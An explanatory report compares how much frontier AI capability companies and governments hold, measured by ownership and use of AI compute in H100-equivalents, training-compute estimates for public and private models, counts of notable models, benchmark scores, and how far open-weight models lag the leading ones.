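# How Much Frontier AI Capability Companies Hold Compared with Governments

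## What is being compared, and in what units

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, together with the resources developers need to build them. This report compares companies and governments by their ability to build or run those systems. Private companies built the leading systems of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. As recently as 2019, however, governments owned the largest supercomputers suited to AI work, which they had built for science. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traces how companies overtook them within a few years.

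Building a model requires different resources from running it. Developers build a model by training it on a large cluster of chips, which processes an enormous amount of text for weeks or months and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the text well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer, though the total is large when serving a billion users. A government might well be able to run a model that it could not have built.

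### Four things to count

Nobody can measure frontier AI capability directly, so researchers count things that tend to accompany it. They can count four of these for both companies and governments: compute, models, AI researchers and money.

Compute, the computing power of AI chips, is the easiest of the four to measure, because a handful of vendors sell most of the chips and report their revenue. But a stock of chips shows only what its holder could do, and much of the world's stock is used for things other than frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the inputs to AI development, put the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has since bought) at only 20% to 30% of the world total at the end of 2025. More compute also does not reliably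 produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found.

Counting models comes closer to measuring capability, but outsiders can count only the models they know about, and a holder with reasons for secrecy may not disclose its models. People can also hold models they didn't build. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the parameters, which others can download to run the model on their own machines.

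Researchers have the know-how that xAI may have been missing. The big companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to learn which training recipes work before starting a long, expensive run, and few people can interpret those experiments well. But a headcount gives every researcher equal weight and doesn't show whether they have chips, and even an excellent team in a ministry cannot train a frontier model without a cluster.

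Money can buy the other three, but export rules may forbid the purchase, or there may not be enough to buy. In a shortage, even a government with a large budget has to wait. The American think tank IFP examined whether the United States should let Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China. IFP notes that if supply is tight, each older chip Nvidia makes for China competes for memory and packaging capacity with newer chips for American and allied buyers.

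### Owning, using, controlling, having access

Suppose a ministry pays a company to let its staff use an AI model to draft letters. The ministry has access to the model under its contract, but the company owns the model, and a third firm may well own the chips and rent them out.

This report uses four terms to distinguish such cases. Ownership means having title to the chips or the model. Use means running work on them, which the ministry does on a very small scale whenever a civil servant sends the model a request. Control means deciding what jobs they do and who gets cut off. Access means being able to obtain the capability by contract or by law, including under a statute that lets a government requisition computing time.

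The distinction between owning and using computing power changes the results a good deal, even among companies. Median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show that OpenAI used more computing power at the end of 2025 than any of the other four developers covered. It owned very little of that computing power, so it would rank near the bottom of a table of owners. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave held the hardware.

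A company's models can also run on chips that the company does not control. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and runs them on its own chips, which OpenAI may have no power to move to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats it as debatable whether such chips belong in OpenAI's total, and its high estimate for them is about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

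For governments, the most common gap is between what they own and what they can access. Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can use many privately owned machines through cloud services, so counting only what states own understates what they can normally use. But a supplier could refuse to serve them, at least where no law compels it to, so counting everything they can access overstates what they would keep in that case.

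Epoch AI assigns ownership of chips to companies without applying strict legal or financial criteria. Some of the hardware it lists under a technology company's name is jointly owned by outside investors or the data centre's developer.

### Classes of holder

A private company is one owned by private investors, whether or not its shares trade on a stock exchange. A government body is a ministry, an agency, a branch of the armed forces or a state-owned laboratory. Universities are a separate category because some are public, some are private, and both kinds get some of their funding from state grants. A state-owned enterprise is a company owned by the state, such as the oil producer Saudi Aramco. A hybrid holder is an organisation or machine whose owners, funders or controllers include both a state and private parties.

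Published datasets use coarser categories. Pilz and colleagues put machines owned by companies in one class and those owned by governments or universities in another. A third class covers machines with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. Read literally, their definition of private ("The owner is a company") would include a machine owned by Aramco.

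Labels can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI lists "China" as the owner of chips that went to companies based in mainland China, though the Chinese government may own none of them. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" to mean computing investments that non-US governments support or arrange in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch thinks companies, not states, own most of the hardware.

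### FLOP and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse the size of a training run, measured in total FLOP, with the speed of a machine, measured in FLOP per second.

Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its leading model of late 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that works well enough for AI. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 800 years to complete the training. Real clusters run below full speed, and Pilz and colleagues assume 40% of it for large training runs. At 40%, 20,000 H100s would finish in roughly 37 days if the whole run used 8-bit numbers.

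Because holders own different chips, a plain chip count is nearly useless for comparing them. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their speeds on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers for chips that cannot handle 8-bit ones. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations per second, about 0.66 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about three and a half times as many H100e as a million Trainium2s.

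All of this relies on the speed printed in a chip's specification, but machines run slower than that for several reasons. A processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that in Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of off-chip memory took more than three years to double. Networking matters too, since thousands of chips must exchange results as they work. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit computing power.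 Software also affects performance. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, which covers a test suite rerun every night to track changes in AI software, holds that software often matters as much as the hardware, if not more.

The choice of number format also skews the comparison. Newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, but the H100e doesn't count that capability. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage over China to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending partly on how widely developers adopt the 4-bit format. The H100e also doesn't count speed at 64-bit arithmetic, the precise kind that physical simulation needs and that the Top500 uses to rank scientific supercomputers. A state laboratory that paid for 64-bit speed will therefore look smaller in H100e than its Top500 rank suggests.

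These omissions are unlikely to reverse a tenfold gap between two holders, but they could reverse a gap of 20% or 30%. A gap that small, measured only in H100e, is therefore weak evidence of which holder has more capability.

### Two tests for "frontier"

Laws tend to define large models by a fixed amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an export rule that the Biden administration issued shortly before leaving office used 10²⁶. Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly as more models pass them. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and an extrapolation of the trend gave around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

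A threshold that moves with the largest training run stays useful for longer than a fixed one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also counts the models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, and forecasts 14 to 16 of them a year from 2025 to 2028. In 2023, when Gemini Ultra was the largest run, models above this threshold accounted for about 90% of the training compute in the paper's data. In other work, Epoch AI has used a narrower definition, the five largest models by compute at the time of publication. The one-tenth threshold suits a comparison with states better, because a government programme could fall just outside the top five and still matter.

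A model is at the frontier by compute if its training used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run at the time. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers publish little about their runs, so larger ones may exist. When Epoch has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a model near the threshold could fall on either side.

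The second test uses benchmark results. A benchmark is a standard set of problems that testers give to many models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable led on software engineering alone, 167 to 164. With leaders this close, the result of a test that admitted only the top scorer would depend on the choice of problems. Measuring distance in time is more workable, so a model is at the frontier by results if it does at least as well on general benchmarks as the best model did a year earlier. The one-year allowance is a judgement, but it is no looser than the compute test's tenfold gap, which equals about 17 months of growth because training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year.

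A holder can pass the compute test without having one of the best general-purpose systems. In March 2024 Saudi Aramco, a state-owned enterprise, unveiled Metabrain, a model with 250 billion parameters. *Saudi Aramco unveils industry’s first generative AI model* (Nadig, 2024) reports that it was trained on seven trillion data points. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so if the data points were pieces of text, the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it marks as low-precision. That is about a fifth of Gemini Ultra's total and was comfortably inside the band at the time. But Aramco presented Metabrain as an industrial model for oil and gas that could predict such things as drilling speeds (Fortune, 2024), so its training compute is not evidence that it ranked among the best general-purpose systems. The same run would also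 fail the compute test by the mid-2026 bar.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, is the opposite case. It passes the test by results but very probably fails on compute. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated it in April 2026 and found its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier, within the one-year limit. DeepSeek's technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, gives a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. To reach 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on that much text, a model would have to use about 260 billion parameters for every token, twenty times as many as the smaller model in the same series. If the limit were six months, V4 Pro would fail on results too, so a verdict of "frontier" or "not frontier" means little unless the lag is given with it.

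## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute

Researchers have measured ownership of AI compute in two ways. Pilz and colleagues listed large AI machines and looked up who owned each one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the number of chips that vendors have sold and works out who bought them. Companies own far more than governments by either measure, but the exact size of the public share is much less certain.

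### Counting machines

Pilz and colleagues found candidate machines through automated Google searches, company announcements and the Top500, among other sources, and then checked them by hand. A machine qualified if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training AI and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI machine. That minimum rose from the equivalent of about 35 H100s in mid-2019 to about 2,000 by March 2025. The list has 501 machines from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones.

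In 2019 companies owned a little under 40% of the total performance on the list, and by 2025 they owned about 80%. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership account for the rest. These figures use 16-bit speed. Counting each machine at its highest speed in any number format common in AI raises the companies' 2025 share to about 85%.

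The leading machines changed hands as well:

| Machine | Owner | Date as leader | 16-bit FLOP per second | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | US government (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | June 2019 | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| Frontier | US government (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | June 2022 | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
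| GenAI 2024a | Meta | June 2024 | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| Colossus | xAI | March 2025 | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Frontier still led in June 2023. By June 2024 Meta had a faster machine, and by March 2025 xAI's Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's and 57 times as fast as Summit. Colossus was about 14 times as fast as Frontier and cost about 12 times as much, so xAI got most of its lead by spending more. These cost figures are rough. Pilz and colleagues expect nine in ten of their estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true figure. The fastest public machine on the list in March 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s.

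Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for leading public ones. At those rates, performance rises nearly 390-fold over six years for company machines and 47-fold for public ones. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives almost the same annual rates (2.7 and 1.8) for each sector's total capacity, so the shift extends well beyond a few record-breaking machines.

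The 15% figure for the public share is probably too high. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing performance, and Pilz and colleagues think it covers government machines much better than company ones. Governments tend to announce their supercomputers, while cloud companies often keep the number and size of theirs vague to avoid informing competitors. The list includes about half of Meta's capacity, few of Google's TPUs, and none of Apple's capacity.

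Public machines make up 15% of the performance on the list, but the list covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. If it included every public machine, the public share of the total would be roughly 1.5% to 3%. If it included half of public capacity, the share would be roughly 3% to 6%. The true share would be 15% only if the list omitted the same proportion of public and private capacity.

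That reasoning is weaker for China, where the state is less open. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Counting any unlisted Chinese state machines would raise the public share. But "public" in this dataset includes universities, so the share that governments themselves own must be smaller than the public share.

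### Counting chips

Sales data include chips that their owners never announced. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from the designer's revenue and reported prices, and then divides the chips among buyers.

Epoch AI's estimate of Microsoft's purchases from Nvidia illustrates the second step. Analysts attributed about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft, and data-centre products typically brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year. If Microsoft bought only data-centre products, it accounted for 19 ÷ 0.88, or roughly 21%, of data-centre revenue. Its estimated share of Nvidia's chips, excluding the models made for China, is therefore about 21%, increased by 3% to 6% because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. The estimate also has to be plausible given Microsoft's published capital spending and Nvidia's statements about how much revenue its largest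 customers bring in.

The estimates attribute all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because each company designs them for its own data centres. They put all Huawei chips in a single category for Chinese buyers. The estimates for xAI and CoreWeave are based on the capacity of their data centres.

By this method, vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of that, roughly five million, and Meta about 2.3 million. The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. The combined share is probably more reliable than the split among the five, because Nvidia has disclosed its revenue from hyperscalers as a group but not from each company.

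Epoch AI elsewhere puts the same five hyperscalers' share at around 60%, but that figure covers only Nvidia chips. The 71% also includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and the hyperscalers own all of Google's and Amazon's chips and most of AMD's. If Nvidia chips made up 65% of the world's compute, for example, the hyperscalers would hold 39% of the total in Nvidia chips and would need 32 of the other 35 percentage points to reach 71%. The share across all chips was also "over 60%" in early 2024, so differences in date can cause confusion too.

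Epoch AI's ownership data have no separate category for governments. The categories are individual named companies, China (all buyers based there) and "Other". "Other" includes scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories, private businesses that buy their own chips, and dozens of "neoclouds", which are newer, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. It presumably also includes most "sovereign AI" projects.

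Subtraction gives a rough ceiling on what governments could own. Hyperscalers held 71% of the world's 20 million H100e, leaving 5.8 million. Of those, CoreWeave had about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, which implies a total of around two million. Subtracting all of these leaves about 2.4 million H100e, or 12% of the world's stock, for all other owners.

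Neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute in that remainder. If they own at least half of the 2.4 million, no more than 6% of the world's AI compute is left for all other owners outside China, including governments, universities and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of its own in 2025. This 6% ceiling is close to the top of the range from the machine list, although the two calculations use different data and dates. It excludes compute owned by the Chinese state, and it counts state-owned companies as companies if they appear under a neocloud's name.

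The sales data also miss some older government machines. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so it leaves out Summit, which uses older Nvidia chips, and Frontier, which uses AMD chips from before 2024. This hardly affects the result, because the two machines together equal about 18,000 H100s, less than 0.1% of the world's stock.

A more serious problem is that H100e probably overstates the capability of older hardware. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language article about Epoch's inference index, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, made up 50% of the world's peak computing speed in mid-2026 but about 73% of its estimated capacity to run AI agents. Owners with mostly Blackwell chips can therefore serve more agents than their H100e total suggests, and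 owners of older machines can serve fewer. The size of the effect is uncertain because when Epoch checked its index against a real model, Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell chip reached about half the predicted throughput.

Any share that governments hold also shrinks quickly unless they keep buying chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to two million H100s in computing power. That is about 45 times the capacity of El Capitan.

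### Who runs work on the chips

Frontier AI developers use well under half of the chips sold. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the current name for xAI's business within SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
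| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, with outside investors |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the chips sold by then were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at about 16 million H100e if installation took one quarter, which would give the five developers 38%. If installation took two quarters, about 12 million were running and the five had about half.

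The width of each interval depends on what the developer has disclosed. OpenAI published the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100e by assuming a likely mix of chips, and an estimate based on reports of OpenAI's cloud spending was broadly similar. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres.

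The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. An internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025, which would suggest only about 700,000 H100e if both companies paid similar prices and grew at a similar pace through the year. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic's spending rose towards the end of the year. If so, the annual bill would understate the compute it had in December.

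Google DeepMind's range is wide because nobody outside Google knows exactly how the company divides its compute. Google owns far more compute than OpenAI uses, but about half of what it uses for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which runs Gemini models for business customers and serves outside clients. The other half supports DeepMind's research, recommendation systems and other internal work. DeepMind could therefore have had a good deal more compute than OpenAI or a good deal less. Meta similarly divides its compute between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose advertisements and posts, and third parties estimated that split at roughly half and half in mid-2025.

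Companies also rent compute from one another. Meta owns a large fleet but has signed deals to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out again. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of its newer site, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had been the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX still owns Colossus 1, which topped the ranking in March 2025, but Anthropic, a direct competitor, now runs its models there.

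Governments can also rent compute, but neither the ownership data nor Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) shows how much they rent. The ownership data count rented chips as the cloud company's. *AI Chip Users* covers only large American developers, mainly because Epoch's researchers know that part of the industry best, so the absence of governments and Chinese companies doesn't mean that they use little. A government would have needed about 14 times the capacity of El Capitan to match even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five.

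### Where the chips are

Chips also fall under the law of the country that hosts them, so their location affects which government could claim access. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Pilz and colleagues had put the United States at about 75% and China at about 15% in March 2025. The similar American shares are some evidence that Pilz and colleagues' list is representative by country, despite its low coverage.

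The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's results, puts the US share of new compute at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the world's chips but less than 10% of their computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

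These shares don't show how much compute Chinese organisations can use, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include rented compute and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e. A separate estimate, based on what China's models would need for training and use, gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude, so it is only a rough check on the two million implied by Epoch's smuggling estimate. National shares show even less about state ownership. Almost all of the American 72% could belong to companies, and the hyperscalers' share of world sales suggests that most of it does.

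The largest sites are private as well. Epoch AI describes Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre, and in May 2026 SpaceX aimed to expand it to about 1.4 million H100e. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

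Oracle supplies OpenAI with compute from a campus in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI estimates had reached about 510,000 H100 equivalents by March 2026. Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated from past growth that the world's leading machine would reach 500,000 in June 2026, so Abilene was three months ahead of the trend.

Abilene is also where OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, according to an announcement by Nvidia and Oracle that Investing News Network carried in October 2026. That many Blackwells have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s, or five to six times as much as El Capitan. The announcement was partly an advertisement for Oracle's cloud, and it doesn't give enough information to calculate the model's training compute, because it omits how long the training took and whether all of it happened at Abilene.

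## Who builds the leading models

Companies own most of the chips and also build nearly all the leading models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, companies built 87 (92%) of the 95 models from 2025 that Epoch AI marks as notable. Companies and universities built five together, academia built one alone, and the remaining two are categorized as "other".

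American organisations accounted for 50 of the models, Chinese ones for 30 and South Korean ones for five. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. A model counts towards every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so some may appear more than once.

Universities produced more notable models than industry until about 2014, and industry's share has grown steadily over the past decade. The totals for 2014 to 2025 still reflect that earlier period, with Stanford and Tsinghua University at 26 models each, one more than Alibaba and twice as many as Anthropic. In 2025, OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

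These figures have no separate category for government laboratories. Stanford HAI presumably counts any models from them under "other". That category has at most two models, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, probably built one of them.

### What makes a model notable

A model qualifies as notable under Epoch AI's *Inclusion* if it meets any one of several criteria. It can have more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result of its time on a recognised benchmark, or comparable historical significance. It also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train and more than 1% as much as the most expensive model so far. Epoch's staff can add other models they judge equally notable.

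Citations take years to build up, so a university model from 2025 could still be added to the list later. Stanford HAI used a February 2026 copy of the database, so its academic count for 2025 may be slightly too low.

Epoch AI also requires reliable documentation that a model exists, and it finds candidates through research papers, news coverage, company releases and benchmarks. Its data therefore exclude models that developers keep secret, including any classified government models and models that companies use only internally.

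The list apparently missed at least one public-sector model, Apertus, which Swiss institutions released in September 2025. The list's only two European entries for that year were one British model and one French model.

Adding Apertus would barely change the sector shares. The count also understates the companies' lead because it gives every model the same weight. The University of Illinois had three notable models in 2025, as many as Meta, whose AI laboratory had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of that year. The two sectors differ much more clearly in the amount of computing that went into each model.

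### Estimating training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate the training compute:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of six. To predict the next token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

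Falcon 180B comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. It has 180 billion parameters, and Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, give its training set as 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The paper also reports the compute directly, as 43,500 petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, so the total is again about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

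Apertus 70B has 70 billion parameters, and *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Featherless AI, a hosting company, says on its page *Apertus v1.5 70B* that a later version, Apertus 1.5, added two trillion tokens, which would bring the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table compares these results with Epoch AI's estimates for company models. The figure for Metabrain, Saudi Aramco's industrial model, also comes from Epoch AI.

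| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Metabrain | Saudi Aramco (state-owned) | March 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
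| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 79 |

Grok 4's training run, the largest known run by a company, used about 80 times as much compute as Apertus 70B's. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on up to 4,096 chips. If each chip ran at 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed, that cluster would need about ten years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

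The ratio of 80 is very uncertain. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate "Speculative", which means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 31 of the estimate. That would put the ratio anywhere from about 2.5 to 2,500. This range is probably too wide for compute, because Epoch gives each model one label for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on whichever of the three Epoch knows least well.

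Other company models also make the bottom of the range unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 8 to 32 times as much as Apertus. A ratio between ten and a few hundred seems reasonable.

The choice of public-sector model matters less. If Metabrain counts as a state model, Grok 4's lead in training compute falls to about 45 times. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes another candidate, a trillion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. Its size alone doesn't determine its training compute, which also depends on how many parameters are active and how much text it was trained on. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is about the same size, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for it is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Intern-S1-Pro used that much, Grok 4 used about 33 times as much.

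The gap was far smaller in 2023. GPT-4 used five to six times as much compute as Falcon 180B, so Falcon would have passed the one-tenth test for a frontier model until Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December. The Abu Dhabi team trained Falcon on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon's cloud. A state institute could approach the compute of the largest training runs without owning a large computer, as long as a few thousand rented chips were enough.

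A model that uses 80 times as much compute as another isn't necessarily 80 times as capable. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (150.0 to 147.4). Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which it credits to careful pruning and selection of the training data.

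Compute is not the only thing that holds public models back. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 on the index after training with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Apertus used. The Swiss team behind Apertus doesn't claim a score close to that. It worked under restrictions that most companies avoid, excluding web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they did so after the page was collected. It also devoted about 40% of its data to languages other than English. Those choices suit a public institution, but some of them probably reduced the model's performance on the usual benchmarks.

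### Benchmark results

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 166. The best publicly built model is harder to identify, partly because the strongest candidates have company partners or are judged by their developers' own claims.

GLM-4.6, released in September 2025, is one of the mixed cases because Epoch AI credits it to both the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, a state university. It scored 141.4, nearly nine points behind GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, and about 25 behind Astra, which came out a year later. Its 90% interval runs from 133 to 147, so the gap to GPT-5 could be anywhere from a few points to more than 15.

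Intern-S1-Pro, from March 2026, may be better. *Intern-S1-Pro* places the model in the top tier of open models for general ability and claims it beats proprietary models at specialised scientific tasks. If it matched Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open models at the time, with a score of 148.2, it would have been 9.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), which OpenAI released the same month. It would also pass the one-year test for a frontier model, since OpenAI's o1, among the best available in March 2025, scored 142.8. But "top tier" is the laboratory's own description, and it could include models several points below Kimi.

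Other public teams have lowered their ambitions. In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim that their model, Apertus, leads only among fully open models, whose developers publish the data and code as well as the parameters. When Apertus 1.5 came out in 2026, project co-leader Imanol Schlag said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

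### Copying open-weight models

Instead of training its own model, a government can copy an open-weight one and adapt it, and the developer can't switch the copy off. If the copy is nearly as good as the world's best model, it hardly matters that the government's own laboratories couldn't have built it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. On average that date was four months earlier. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

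The four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. To allow for noise in the index, Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. An 8-point gap is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

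Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more closely to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results.

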